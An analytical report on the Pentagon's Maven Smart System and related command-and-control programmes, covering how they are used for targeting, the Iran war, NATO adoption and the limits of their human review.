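Computer vision may not help much in finding buildings whose occupants have changed, because they often look the same from above. Software that compares new images with old ones could flag a new wall or playground if someone has set it to watch that site, but an analyst would still need to follow up the alert.

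In the Minab case, Air Force Times reports, sources told CNN that CENTCOM had used outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. The Decoder reports that MARS, an automated system meant to replace the ageing US target database, is years behind schedule. Faster detection finds vehicles and other objects in new images, but someone still has to review the old database entries, so it does little to reduce that backlog.

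### What the ranking leaves out

Ranking can have much the same effect as a threshold. If software lists 500 possible targets and staff have time to examine 50, nobody looks at the other 450, even though they remain in the database. The order depends on what the software measures and how much weight it gives each measurement.

*Point, click, destroy* reports that MSS compares strike options by the munitions each plane is carrying. The Pentagon's demonstrations show that it also compares them by time, distance and fuel.

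Suppose, as another invented case, that one aircraft can strike a launcher in six minutes with a large bomb and another can do so in 14 minutes with a small one. A list sorted by time puts the large bomb first. If there is a clinic 80 metres from the launcher, the small bomb may be better, but a table of time, distance, fuel and munitions has no column for the clinic, for how certain the identification is, or for when someone last checked it. Every row is a way to strike, so waiting or sending another drone does not appear as an option. Staff are supposed to consider these things elsewhere in the process, but nothing in the table prompts them to.

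What the system leaves out can also affect the attacking force. According to Defense One, the war with Iran showed that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions. Without that, planners may choose the best weapon for today's target even though the force will need it more next month. By September 2026 the Pentagon was working to add readiness, supply-chain and budget data to MSS.

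Ranking the targets themselves is harder because importance, unlike fuel, has no unit of measurement. Air Force Times reports that Anthropic's language model Claude ranked targets by strategic importance in MSS. A single score for importance combines judgements about the enemy's plans, the likely effect of a strike and the commander's aims. A user who sees only the final order cannot tell which of these judgements put a target near the top. A language model that summarises the list may also leave items out.

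In June 2025, Palantir engineers demonstrated a separate tool, Collateral Concern Check, which searches for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places within a set distance of a proposed target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* explains that the search always includes the no-strike list. The customer chooses the other datasets, the radius and the number of checks. With a radius of 100 metres, the search would miss a school 120 metres away. It would also miss a school next to the target if none of the datasets searched included it.

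The no-strike list can be out of date, and news reports, aid workers' documents, videos and social media posts often contain newer information about civilians. These are hard to search by hand quickly enough for a targeting cycle. Palantir's software can scan them with AI and suggest additions to the list, which a user confirms or rejects. This could fill some gaps, but only if someone has published something about the place and the customer has connected the source to the software.

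MSS puts yellow boxes around potential targets and outlines protected places and friendly forces in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. A building without a blue outline may be unprotected or a protected site that nobody has recorded, and the two look the same on the screen.

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who supports such tools, doubts they would apply in a war with China. He expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and says important commanders would be in deep bunkers away from civilians. A Pentagon official told the magazine that speed would greatly increase the risk to civilians. Deptula's argument is convincing for a bunker or a fleet at sea, but less so for a port or railway yard in a city, because so many targets a day would leave less time to look for civilians there.

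A correct detection can leave out the most important fact, such as whether the people in a vehicle are fighters. Shabibi writes that during the Barisha raid, for example, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

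*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so outsiders cannot determine whether Maven caused the rise in deaths or test the claim that better detection has saved civilians.

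## What is the Maven Smart System, and how do US commands and NATO use it?

"Maven" can mean a Pentagon programme, a set of object-recognition models or a piece of software, and people often do not specify which. The programme, Project Maven, began in 2017. Its models label vehicles, ships and people in imagery with a success rate of about 60%, and critics who quote Maven's error rate are referring to these models. Officers use the software, the Maven Smart System (MSS), to see the map and plan strikes, and those who praise Maven probably mean MSS. The models and the software can improve independently of each other. CSIS describes the models' detections as one of many feeds into MSS.

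### From drone video to command software

In 2017 analysts often watched drone video for 16 hours a day, looking for small signs of a threat. That year Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, set up a team led by Drew Cukor to apply AI to military work. Cukor's engineers thought models could scan the video and alert an analyst to anything of interest. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that this idea was "correct but insufficient". Even the best models were little use while analysts still had to turn between eight unconnected screens and pass on their findings in PowerPoint.

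Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir joined soon afterwards, at first as one supplier among many. Probasco counted at least 21 companies that worked on MSS, and her interviewees suggested there may have been as many as 70. The contractor ECS Federal added and dropped companies as the work required, in 90-day development cycles. Sometimes several companies got the same task so that the programme could compare their approaches. Palantir later became joint lead contractor with ECS, as the main supplier of the interface and the workflow software.

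The project's purpose also changed, from helping people watch video to helping them choose targets and fire at them. The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Cukor, but he was more interested in connecting intelligence with operations. He found allies at the 18th Airborne Corps in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, its AI fires officer, and General Michael Kurilla, who later led CENTCOM. Kurilla judged the project by how efficiently the corps could target. Money that intelligence officials had planned to spend on analysis went to the corps' artillery instead, which caused friction.

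In 2022 the Biden administration divided the programme. NGA took the imagery work, including the detection models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the MSS licences and managed the functions that handle text. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year MSS contract that allowed total orders of up to $480 million, and a year later it raised that limit to nearly $1.3 billion. The first order was for $153 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands poised to scale targeting capabilities via Palantir’s Maven system*.

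On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record by the end of September. That status gives a programme its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight calls it "as permanent a position as a program can get" in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Feinberg wants MSS at the centre of CJADC2, and he moved its administration and oversight from NGA to a program office in the CDAO. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for MSS and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

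NGA's Maven programme, which includes the models, had already become a program of record in 2023. The journalist Katrina Manson told DefenseScoop that she read the memo as leaving that programme unchanged, though she intended to check. If she is right, one office now manages the software while NGA manages the models that feed it.

Probasco told DefenseScoop that MSS had grown so fast because it had "very little structure", and she wondered whether its new status as a program of record would squash innovation. But she also said that the services had not organised proper training because MSS had lacked that status. By early 2026, tens of thousands of people had MSS accounts, but the Army was still writing its standard course for the system.

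### One target on the screen

Stanley demonstrated MSS at a Palantir conference in March 2026. The demonstration and what Palantir executives told reporters in 2024 show how a user might handle the long vehicle from the earlier sections.

The user starts with a map and switches layers of data on or off. The available layers, like the rest of the interface, depend on the user's role and clearance. A detection model finds vehicles in drone video and puts yellow boxes around them.

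The user then checks the label. Andrew Locke of Palantir said that people use their expertise to verify that what the AI suggested "is actually there". If the user agrees that the vehicle is a launcher, they can move it into a targeting workflow with a few clicks. The software gathers the data attached to the detection, such as its location, and fills in a target nomination in the format the headquarters already uses.

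The nomination appears on a board with the other proposed targets, where staff carry out the remaining checks in an order that depends on the headquarters. According to Locke, each organisation can write its own procedures into the software. MSS therefore requires a legal review or a second look at the intelligence only if the headquarters has built that step into its workflow.

Next, the software ranks ways to strike the launcher, and the user chooses one. Once the chain of command approves the request, the user orders the strike from the same screen and can watch it on drone video. Analysts examine the damage, and MSS can store their assessment for whoever decides whether to strike again.

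In the MSS step that Palantir and CSIS describe as human validation, a person only confirms a model's label. For example, a user can correctly confirm that a yellow box contains a lorry without learning whose it is. Validation in *JP 3-60* is broader and concerns the commander's guidance and the law.

The demonstration also shows only one way for a target to enter the system, which is to appear in new imagery, as in dynamic targeting. A headquarters building that planners chose months earlier comes from a target database and does not need a yellow box. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists detection separately from "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution", and the public has seen much less of the latter.

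In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), an anonymous former senior defence official called the video an "extended Palantir commercial". The official said that it did not show everything MSS does and had wrongly led people to conclude that AI was running the war in the Middle East. A staged demonstration is good evidence that a function exists, but it cannot show how often staff use the function, how long they spend on each step or how often they reject the software's suggestions.

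The same official distinguished between a system for sharing a picture and one for command and control. With the first, staff develop targets and then hand them to people elsewhere for review, whereas with the second they could do the targeting in MSS itself. The official thought the new status could encourage that change and called it "a big deal". Review in a separate system may be slow, but reviewers can look at something other than the screen where the target was developed.

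### What did Scarlet Dragon test?

The best-known evidence for MSS is Probasco's comparison of a cell of about 20 people with the 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. It comes from her study of Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system.

Probasco's team wanted to find out what it took to build MSS. They interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise in June 2023. They considered it inappropriate to publish details of the system or its use. The study is a careful account of leadership, contracts and engineering, and most of its recommendations are about those subjects.

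Probasco makes the comparison with 2003 in two sentences, without a footnote or data, and does not define performance or give the number of targets, the time taken or the conditions. A summary by CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the study, describes the result as an "artillery firing efficiency" equal to the best in recent history. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that 20 soldiers "managed the same workload", which is a larger claim, because a small team could process each target as quickly without being able to handle as many. The 2003 cell covered a wide area and many targets during a real invasion.

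The study also does not compare the accuracy of the targets. Scarlet Dragon began with simple simulations and built up to live fire at practice targets, which, unlike real targets, do not move into schools or turn out to belong to civilians. Two cells could therefore be rated equally efficient even if one chose far more wrong targets. O'Callaghan's separate 2021 test measured precision, and analysts working with the models did well, but it did not compare them with the 2003 cell.

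It is also unclear who is counted among the 20. Engineers from the companies worked next to the soldiers during exercises, taught them to use the software and collected complaints. A unit in combat may not have that help. The finding makes it plausible that a cell can manage with far fewer people, especially as so much of the old work was fetching data, but it does not show that 20 people can replace 2,000 in a war.

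The study offers some evidence in favour of human checking. Some soldiers at first doubted that AI would help the artillery. They later came to rely on MSS, but switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy had fallen. In another case they saw that changing weather had affected an algorithm, and the developers improved it. These soldiers knew the system well and had its developers close by, and both conditions become harder to meet as the number of users grows.

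### A hundred thousand users

MSS has gained both data sources and users. CENTCOM's version had 179 data sources in 2024. Across the US military, MSS had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had over 100,000, according to James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defence, quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Palantir claims that the number of users doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would have grown to about 50,000 in January and roughly 127,000 in late September, so Mazol's figures fit the claim fairly well.

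In May 2026 Stanley attributed a fourfold increase in users to the war with Iran and put the total at over 50,000. Mazol's total for January was already about 50,000, so the increase can hardly refer to all users. It may refer to daily users or to users in one command.

An account also does not show how much someone uses the system. Stanley described hundreds of people working with shared material at the same time, a small fraction of 50,000. He also wants to extend AI-enabled tools to more than three million people across the Pentagon.

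The Marine Corps first tried MSS with a limited number of users in each of its three expeditionary forces. In August 2025 it bought unlimited access for many units on the military's secret-level network, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025). The announcement says the main aim was to help these units track activity at sea, coordinate strikes and keep forces supplied. It also tells users where to find short training videos and to expect heavy demand for instructors.

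From 1 October 2026, the Marine Corps extended Maven Smart System (MSS) access to authorised personnel at every level, including the reserves, on every network they may use. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, quotes an anonymous source saying this covers the unclassified, secret and top secret versions. The Marine Corps describes MSS as government-owned but contractor-operated.

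The Army was also catching up on MSS training. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026) reports that Mike Clowser, who leads the Army's training plan for MSS, wanted courses ready quickly because units were receiving the software so fast. In March 2026 his team was developing a standard eight-hour course for operators, and the Army's staff college planned to add MSS to its curriculum. Eight hours is probably enough to learn the interface, but learning when a detector fails in snow or how old a database record is would take longer and would need instructors who already know these things.

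Officials agree that MSS has replaced several older systems, but their counts vary. Stanley mentioned eight screens in his testimony, "eight or nine" systems in his demonstration and "six, eight, ten" in September 2026. He didn't name the systems in any of these statements, and the number may well differ between headquarters. European Command and the CDAO have worked to turn MSS into what they call a Decision Advantage Environment, which is meant to replace the command's older common operational picture. The Army also intends MSS to automate tasks that soldiers used to do in its Command Post Computing Environment. Transportation Command, by contrast, told DefenseScoop that MSS is one of several tools it uses.

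Retyping a target into another system was slow, but it gave someone a chance to notice when the two systems' records differed. If both records now come from the same database, any error in it will appear in both, and comparing them won't reveal it.

### CENTCOM's war with Iran

The largest known use of MSS began on 28 February 2026, when the United States attacked Iran in Operation Epic Fury. CENTCOM announced the next day that US forces had struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Weapons of ‘Epic Fury’*. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of about 6,000 after 13 days, and a later edition gives more than 11,000 after 29 days. The White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days. The daily averages in the table are calculated from these rounded totals.

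| Days since the war began | Targets struck | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 13 | About 6,000 | About 420 |
| 29 | Over 11,000 | About 310 |
| 38 | Over 13,000 | About 220 |

The first day was by far the busiest. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the campaign "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" for this set of targets. MSS may have helped staff to update the list, match weapons to targets and coordinate so many attacks at once, but the long planning means it did not find 1,000 targets in a day.

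The later figures probably better reflect how quickly staff could develop new targets, since fewer targets would have come from the original list. But the rate also depends on aircraft, munitions, weather, orders and how many worthwhile targets remain, so its fall doesn't show that MSS became less useful. The first day's figure doesn't show how fast the software can find targets either.

Stanley told Congress that MSS and a companion system, the War Data Platform, had "enabled" strikes on more than 13,000 targets. The White House gave the same total for the entire campaign, so he was counting every target in the war, whether the software had found, ranked or merely displayed it. Measuring what MSS added would require knowing how many targets the same forces could have struck without it. CSIS says the number struck on the first day was ten times what was possible before MSS, but does not explain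 how it calculated that ratio.

Claims about time also cover different activities. Stanley said that targeting had gone from "days into seconds", but in the same testimony he said that CENTCOM needed hours instead of weeks to synchronise its targeting. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said that AI tools could reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds, though DefenseScoop notes that he did not name the tools. In the same month he also said that they sift through vast amounts of data in seconds. That is much easier to believe than a complete targeting process taking seconds, because the decision that follows a search can take hours.

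Cooper said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Officers have described what the software did for them only in general terms, and the more detailed accounts come from unnamed sources. Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours*, which relays reporting by *The Washington Post*, states that MSS, with the language model Claude, suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. One source said that the combination had turned weeks of battle planning into "real-time operations".

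These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because software can write and rank the whole target list while a person approves every strike on it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a cycle of this kind, in which commanders ask for lists by type of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and the system produces new lists from damage reports within minutes. The important questions are then how much the approving officer knows about each target and how often that officer rejects one.

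### Does the checking keep up?

CSIS bases its claim that speed does not reduce rigour on the MSS interface, which lets users assign tasks and check AI-generated labels. It infers this from the software's design and gives no figures for how often users reject labels, how long they take to check them or how many mistakes they catch.

The opposite worry is also based mainly on reasoning. In Klare's article, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a research institute in London, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because people tend to rely on what a machine tells them, which researchers call automation bias. The article includes no measurements of reviews in the Iran war, and it remains unclear whether AI had any part in the strike on the school in Minab.

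Stanley's own case for AI gives Amaral some support. He said that people who watch video for 16 hours "get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things". Someone who confirms yellow boxes all day could get tired too. If nearly all the boxes are right, staying attentive may be even harder, because there is so little to correct.

The speed of the campaign does not seem to have made careful review impossible by itself. If one person spent half an hour reviewing each target, 420 targets a day would require 210 hours of work, or about 26 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, and planners could have spread much of that over the months before the war. A command the size of CENTCOM could find the staff, although the real load would be heavier because reviewers must also deal with targets they reject, and some targets need several specialists.

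Whether validation keeps up therefore depends largely on how a command chooses to staff it. If a command uses MSS to cut a cell from 2,000 people to 20, it cannot give each of 1,000 targets a day half an hour of review. Twenty people on eight-hour shifts have 160 hours between them, or less than ten minutes per target, and they have other work to do. A command could instead use MSS while keeping more of its staff as reviewers. The Pentagon has published its gains in speed but not the number of reviewers or the time they took, so outsiders cannot tell which CENTCOM did.

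Feinberg's memo could improve matters, since he wrote that the new status would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability. He also let officials adjust the timetable if any transition task threatened delivery of MSS to the forces. The anonymous former official worried that the Pentagon was moving too fast to find security flaws. Northern Command and Transportation Command told DefenseScoop they had no concerns, while CENTCOM and several others referred its questions to the Pentagon, which declined to answer.

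### Beyond targeting

By March 2026 every US combatant command used MSS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Some of these commands do not need it for strikes.

General Gregory Guillot, the head of Northern Command, which defends North America, said in August 2024 that MSS would help "eliminate the lines on the map that separate combatant commands". A few weeks earlier, American and Canadian fighters had intercepted two Russian and two Chinese bombers flying together in the air defence zone off Alaska. Such aircraft can pass from one command's area into another's, and if each command keeps its own operational picture, the second may have to start a new track. Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* reports that Guillot also wanted to share live data on targets and logistics, and expected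 his command to finish moving to MSS that autumn.

Space Command uses MSS to manage what it calls the adversary space order of battle, a record of a possible enemy's satellites and other space systems. Whiting (2025), in *Gen. Stephen Whiting’s remarks at Space Symposium 40 keynote address*, said that the command's operations centre was using the software and that it streamlined reports between that centre and subordinate ones. He also said that language models in MSS helped to anticipate threats and combine intelligence from several agencies. Objects in orbit mostly follow predictable paths, so they are easier to track than lorries in a forest. Working out what a satellite is for, or whether it is about to manoeuvre towards another one, is much harder than tracking it.

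Whiting added that the command was considering MSS for "space control" missions, which can include attacks on an enemy's space systems. Space Command may therefore go from using MSS to keep a record of things to using it to act against them, as the 18th Airborne Corps did.

Logistics is less advanced. MSS includes a tool called LogX, and the Marines want to use the system to see what supplies their units have. But when Stanley spoke about the Iran war in September 2026, he doubted that US supply chains could sustain a pace of 13,000 strikes in 38 days for months or years. According to Harper's report, he said the Pentagon was very good at using data tactically, but not at connecting its supply data all the way back to procurement. Most of that data comes from outside the battlefield, and drones can't collect it. For example, someone has to record that a factory is late with a component, and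 the factory's owner may not want to share that information.

### NATO's version

NATO bought its own version, MSS NATO, on 25 March 2025. The alliance took six months to go from setting out its requirements to acquiring the system, one of its fastest purchases ever, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) from NCIA, NATO's communications and information agency. An official told Janes (2025) that members had agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition and that nine NATO countries already used Maven in real operations.

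NATO's users of the Maven Smart System are in Allied Command Operations, which plans and conducts the alliance's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Belgium. By March 2026, SHAPE and the joint force command at Brunssum in the Netherlands had the system, and a third headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to receive it that spring. Staff of the Italian-based corps that leads NATO's Allied Reaction Force finished a course on it in January (NRDC-ITA, 2026).

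Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander at NATO's JFC Norfolk, said of Maven, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). He thought NATO needed to be careful about how it put data into the system and took data out.

On 22 June 2026 MSS NATO reached a milestone that several reports call full operational capability, and that NATO's Joint Warfare Centre describes more narrowly in *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NCIA confirmed that the software met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, and NATO's security board allowed it to run on the alliance's classified network. The system was still being introduced across the subordinate headquarters, so the milestone does not show that every headquarters can fight with it.

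NATO has tested the system in exercises, first using it in Steadfast Deterrence in May 2025. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), published by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, reports that Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, described a later exercise, Steadfast Duel, as the command's first real test of the system. In Steadfast Deterrence 2026, the centre's commander, Major General Ruprecht von Butler, said that his staff had tested functions that automated the writing of the exercise and the responses of the opposing force. These functions save work for the people who run an exercise, but testing them does not show how well MSS NATO finds or checks targets.

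The system has more than 10,000 users, David told SIGNAL Media in *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, although the task force behind it had only eight people and was due to double in size. NATO built more than 50 applications into the system during 2025, according to a post by David cited in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). The system's language models include some from Meta and the French company Mistral.

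Restrictions on the use of intelligence are a bigger problem for an alliance than for a single country's military, because each member decides what others may do with the intelligence it shares. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, gave SIGNAL Media the example of a commercial satellite image that a country shares on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. In the past, people had to remember the condition. MSS NATO can attach it to the image as a tag, which keeps the image out of the targeting workflow.

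The tag works only if someone applies it correctly, and it can also prevent a planner working on a target from seeing an image that a colleague has open for another purpose. If that image shows children outside the building, the restriction could hide a reason not to strike. The risk depends on whether the staff who vet targets work inside the restricted workflow or can see everything NATO holds on the location.

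David says that NATO fully owns its data and runs the software on its own servers. Some members also want their own system. Poland signed a contract with Palantir for MSS in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*), worth $300 million according to Udinmwen (2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*). Polish officers could then have one Maven map from their own ministry and another from NATO, with different feeds and different rules about what each may show.

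## How far has the Pentagon got in connecting its forces' data?

The US Army, Navy and Air Force each built their own systems for following and directing a battle, so officers in a headquarters that commands all three have for years had to piece the picture together from several maps. In 2019 the Pentagon set out to connect these systems and called the aim Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). In 2023 it extended the aim to allies and renamed it Combined JADC2 (CJADC2).

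CJADC2 is not a system that anyone can buy or install. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, collected the Pentagon's descriptions of CJADC2 from 2020 to 2024. In these, the Pentagon said that CJADC2 is not a program of record, a platform or "a concept with a singular defined end-state". Without a defined end-state, CJADC2 can never be late or finished, so the best way to judge progress is to look at what data particular forces can now share.

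A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard the original slogan of connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter" as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 the team that coordinates CJADC2 completed a list of 12 functions the connected systems should perform, such as tracking a target persistently and sharing data with allies.

### Why the pictures did not join

Suppose a Navy patrol aircraft spots a missile launcher on a coast, and only an Army battery has a weapon in range. The aircraft's report first has to get out of the Navy's system. The services bought most of their systems to do one job well, and contractors often used their own designs and formats. Some contractors also kept control of the interface that another program would use to request the data.

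Even if two systems use the same data format, they may be on different networks, because the military restricts each level of classified data to certain networks. An analyst then reads a report on one screen and retypes it on another, which the Pentagon calls the "swivel chair" method. Officials told GAO that moving data between classification levels causes some of the longest delays.

An allied battery would have a further problem if someone had tagged the report as closed to foreigners, because such tags are hard to change, even when they were too strict from the start. One database with such a tag is critical to cooperation between the United States, Britain and Australia. Allies also need agreements with each other. The United States may share data with both Australia and Japan, but it cannot put them on the same network if those two have no agreement.

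Connecting the data is also harder because each service tends to fund its own projects before joint ones, and intelligence agencies often don't share their data with the wider department.

Software can convert data from one format to another, but someone with authority has to decide whether a Japanese officer may read an Australian report. The officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on several of these problems, and the leaders of CJADC2 said solving them was beyond their purview.

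Williams (2026) reports in *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network* that recent exercises brought the Army and its foreign partners closer to a single-screen system. A week later, Williams's *The Pentagon’s IT agency wants to bridge network gaps in the Pacific* (2026) quoted the deputy commander of US forces in the region as saying that the old ways of connecting with partners were "simply no longer sufficient".

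### Many projects without a common plan

GAO's auditors spoke to officials from all 11 combatant commands. Several could not explain how their work contributed to CJADC2. The Pentagon had written a strategy, an implementation plan, reference designs and campaign plans, but none of these included guidance for commands on which investments to choose or how to measure progress.

Meanwhile, the commands went ahead with separate systems, and each system's picture was shared only among its users. CENTCOM and European Command had different systems for sharing data with partners. Special Operations Command had its own common operational picture, and the Pacific command was developing another for targeting.

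GAO warned that projects would continue largely in isolation and that CJADC2 would arrive much more slowly, "if at all". It recommended a framework to guide spending and track progress, a way to share lessons, and a plan for addressing the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two and partly with the first, arguing that its process for managing related programmes would serve the same purpose once it matured. GAO lists all three recommendations as open.

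An audit of plans cannot show how well any particular connection works, and GAO notes that some successes are classified. The best public results come from the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), which the CDAO runs about every three months on operational networks with live data. They led Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, to announce in February 2024 that the Pentagon had a "minimum viable" CJADC2 (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). In software, that phrase means a first version that is just good enough to use.

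In one case the CDAO joined two large data systems so that planners could see supply problems in a plan while they were still writing it. Before that, planners gathered information from operations and logistics staff separately and combined it in documents and slides. Some combatant commands now use the new method.

CENTCOM also told GAO that tools from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. GAO does not give the starting number or say how many of the targets were correct. CSIS's tenfold figure for the first day of the Iran war may come from this claim. If so, it is an estimate CENTCOM made at least ten months before the war.

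The 18th Airborne Corps told GAO that its targeting team had processed 55 targets a day during a real operation. Officials believed that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000 a day, about 90 times as many. The corps also said that other units would find its methods hard to copy because nobody had written them down as formal guidelines.

### Who should shoot?

The Joint Fires Network is meant to coordinate fire across the services, so that a bomber, a submarine and an Army battery don't all fire at one enemy ship and leave the next one alone. It began in 2019 with a possible war against China in mind, and one official summed up the problem as "who should shoot who?", according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Fires Network will complete transition from R&D to acquisition program* (2025). The network puts the services' targeting data and firing tasks into one shared store that planners at a combatant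 command and the units below it can use.

The Pacific command ran the Joint Fires Network prototype until 1 October 2025, when an Air Force-led office with staff from the other services took over. In *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network*, an article from the Air Force organisation in charge, Blumenstein writes that the network "outperforms legacy networks" but gives no measurements.

The same organisation is joining roughly 50 Air Force and Space Force programmes into what it calls the Battle Network. These include the Advanced Battle Management System, which GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) described as the Air Force's contribution to the wider effort. In September 2025 Major General Luke Cropsey, who led the work, expected to wait another three months for a draft plan to merge the network's overlapping and outdated systems.

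The Navy's Project Overmatch is meant to keep ships and landing forces connected when they are far apart and an enemy is interfering with their communications. GAO's 2025 audit describes the purpose of both services' programmes but reports no test results for either and calls their contribution to CJADC2 unclear.

### The Army's prototype

Much more is public about the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which has four layers. Radios and satellite links carry the data, computers and cloud services store it, a data layer puts it into a common form, and applications show it to soldiers. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), about 89 percent of the $3.3 billion that the Army requested for NGC2 in 2026 was for the two layers that carry and store data, and only 4 percent was for the data layer.

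On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, rated it "very high risk" in a memo. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorised user could open all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log users' actions. It also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws awaiting assessment.

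This prototype let too many people see its data, whereas the usual complaint about Pentagon data is that too few can. It had no log, so investigators would also have struggled to find out who had misused a secret report. Chiulli was most concerned that an enemy could get into the system and stay there unnoticed.

Anduril, which led the team of developers, called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns. Its partner, Palantir, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform, but this statement did not cover the other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the developers had fixed many problems within days or weeks and that probably only one application still had vulnerabilities. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*,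 does not say which problems they fixed or how the Army checked. That December, Congress considered withholding half of NGC2's development money until it had proof that the system worked, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

By August 2026 the Army was scanning every application's code and assessing its risks before letting it into the system, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). During a recent test, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically. These measures address the memo's complaints about untested software. Axios does not report whether the system now limits users to the data their clearance allows.

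The largest test took place in July 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 for ten days in the Mojave Desert. They carried tablets that showed friendly forces, vehicles and buildings, and many found the live location tracking useful. But DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often, and some applications lacked data that soldiers needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use the tablets.

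An evaluation of an earlier exercise had found the communications resilient but noted that nobody had stressed them fully, as the desert later did. Lost connections affect the operational picture as well as radio communication, because a disconnected tablet can show only where other units were when it last received data.

Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The Army decided to start supplying it to other units anyway, beginning with the headquarters of I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific. It hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, wants all the divisions equipped in two or three years.

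GAO found in August 2026 that the Army had no schedule for which units would get the system after 2027 and no estimate of its lifetime cost. The full set of equipment for the 4th Infantry Division costs over $1 billion. At that price, 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, excluding the corps headquarters and upkeep. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to produce both a schedule and an estimate.

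### One platform or several?

In its 2027 budget request, the Pentagon favours MSS as its top-level platform. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists the request's $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network as funding for CJADC2. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that the budget line for MSS licences and related engineering would grow from about $240 million in 2026 to over $2 billion in 2027, and stay above $1.9 billion a year until 2031. Over $1.5 billion of the 2027 money would give more people access to MSS.

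The budget documents call for command software on "a single pane of glass" within a year. CDAO officials had told GAO in 2025 that the department would have no single data store or integration layer. One screen can draw on many separate stores, so the two statements are compatible. But the rules on releasing data and the disputes over who owns it would remain even if the Pentagon bought more licences.

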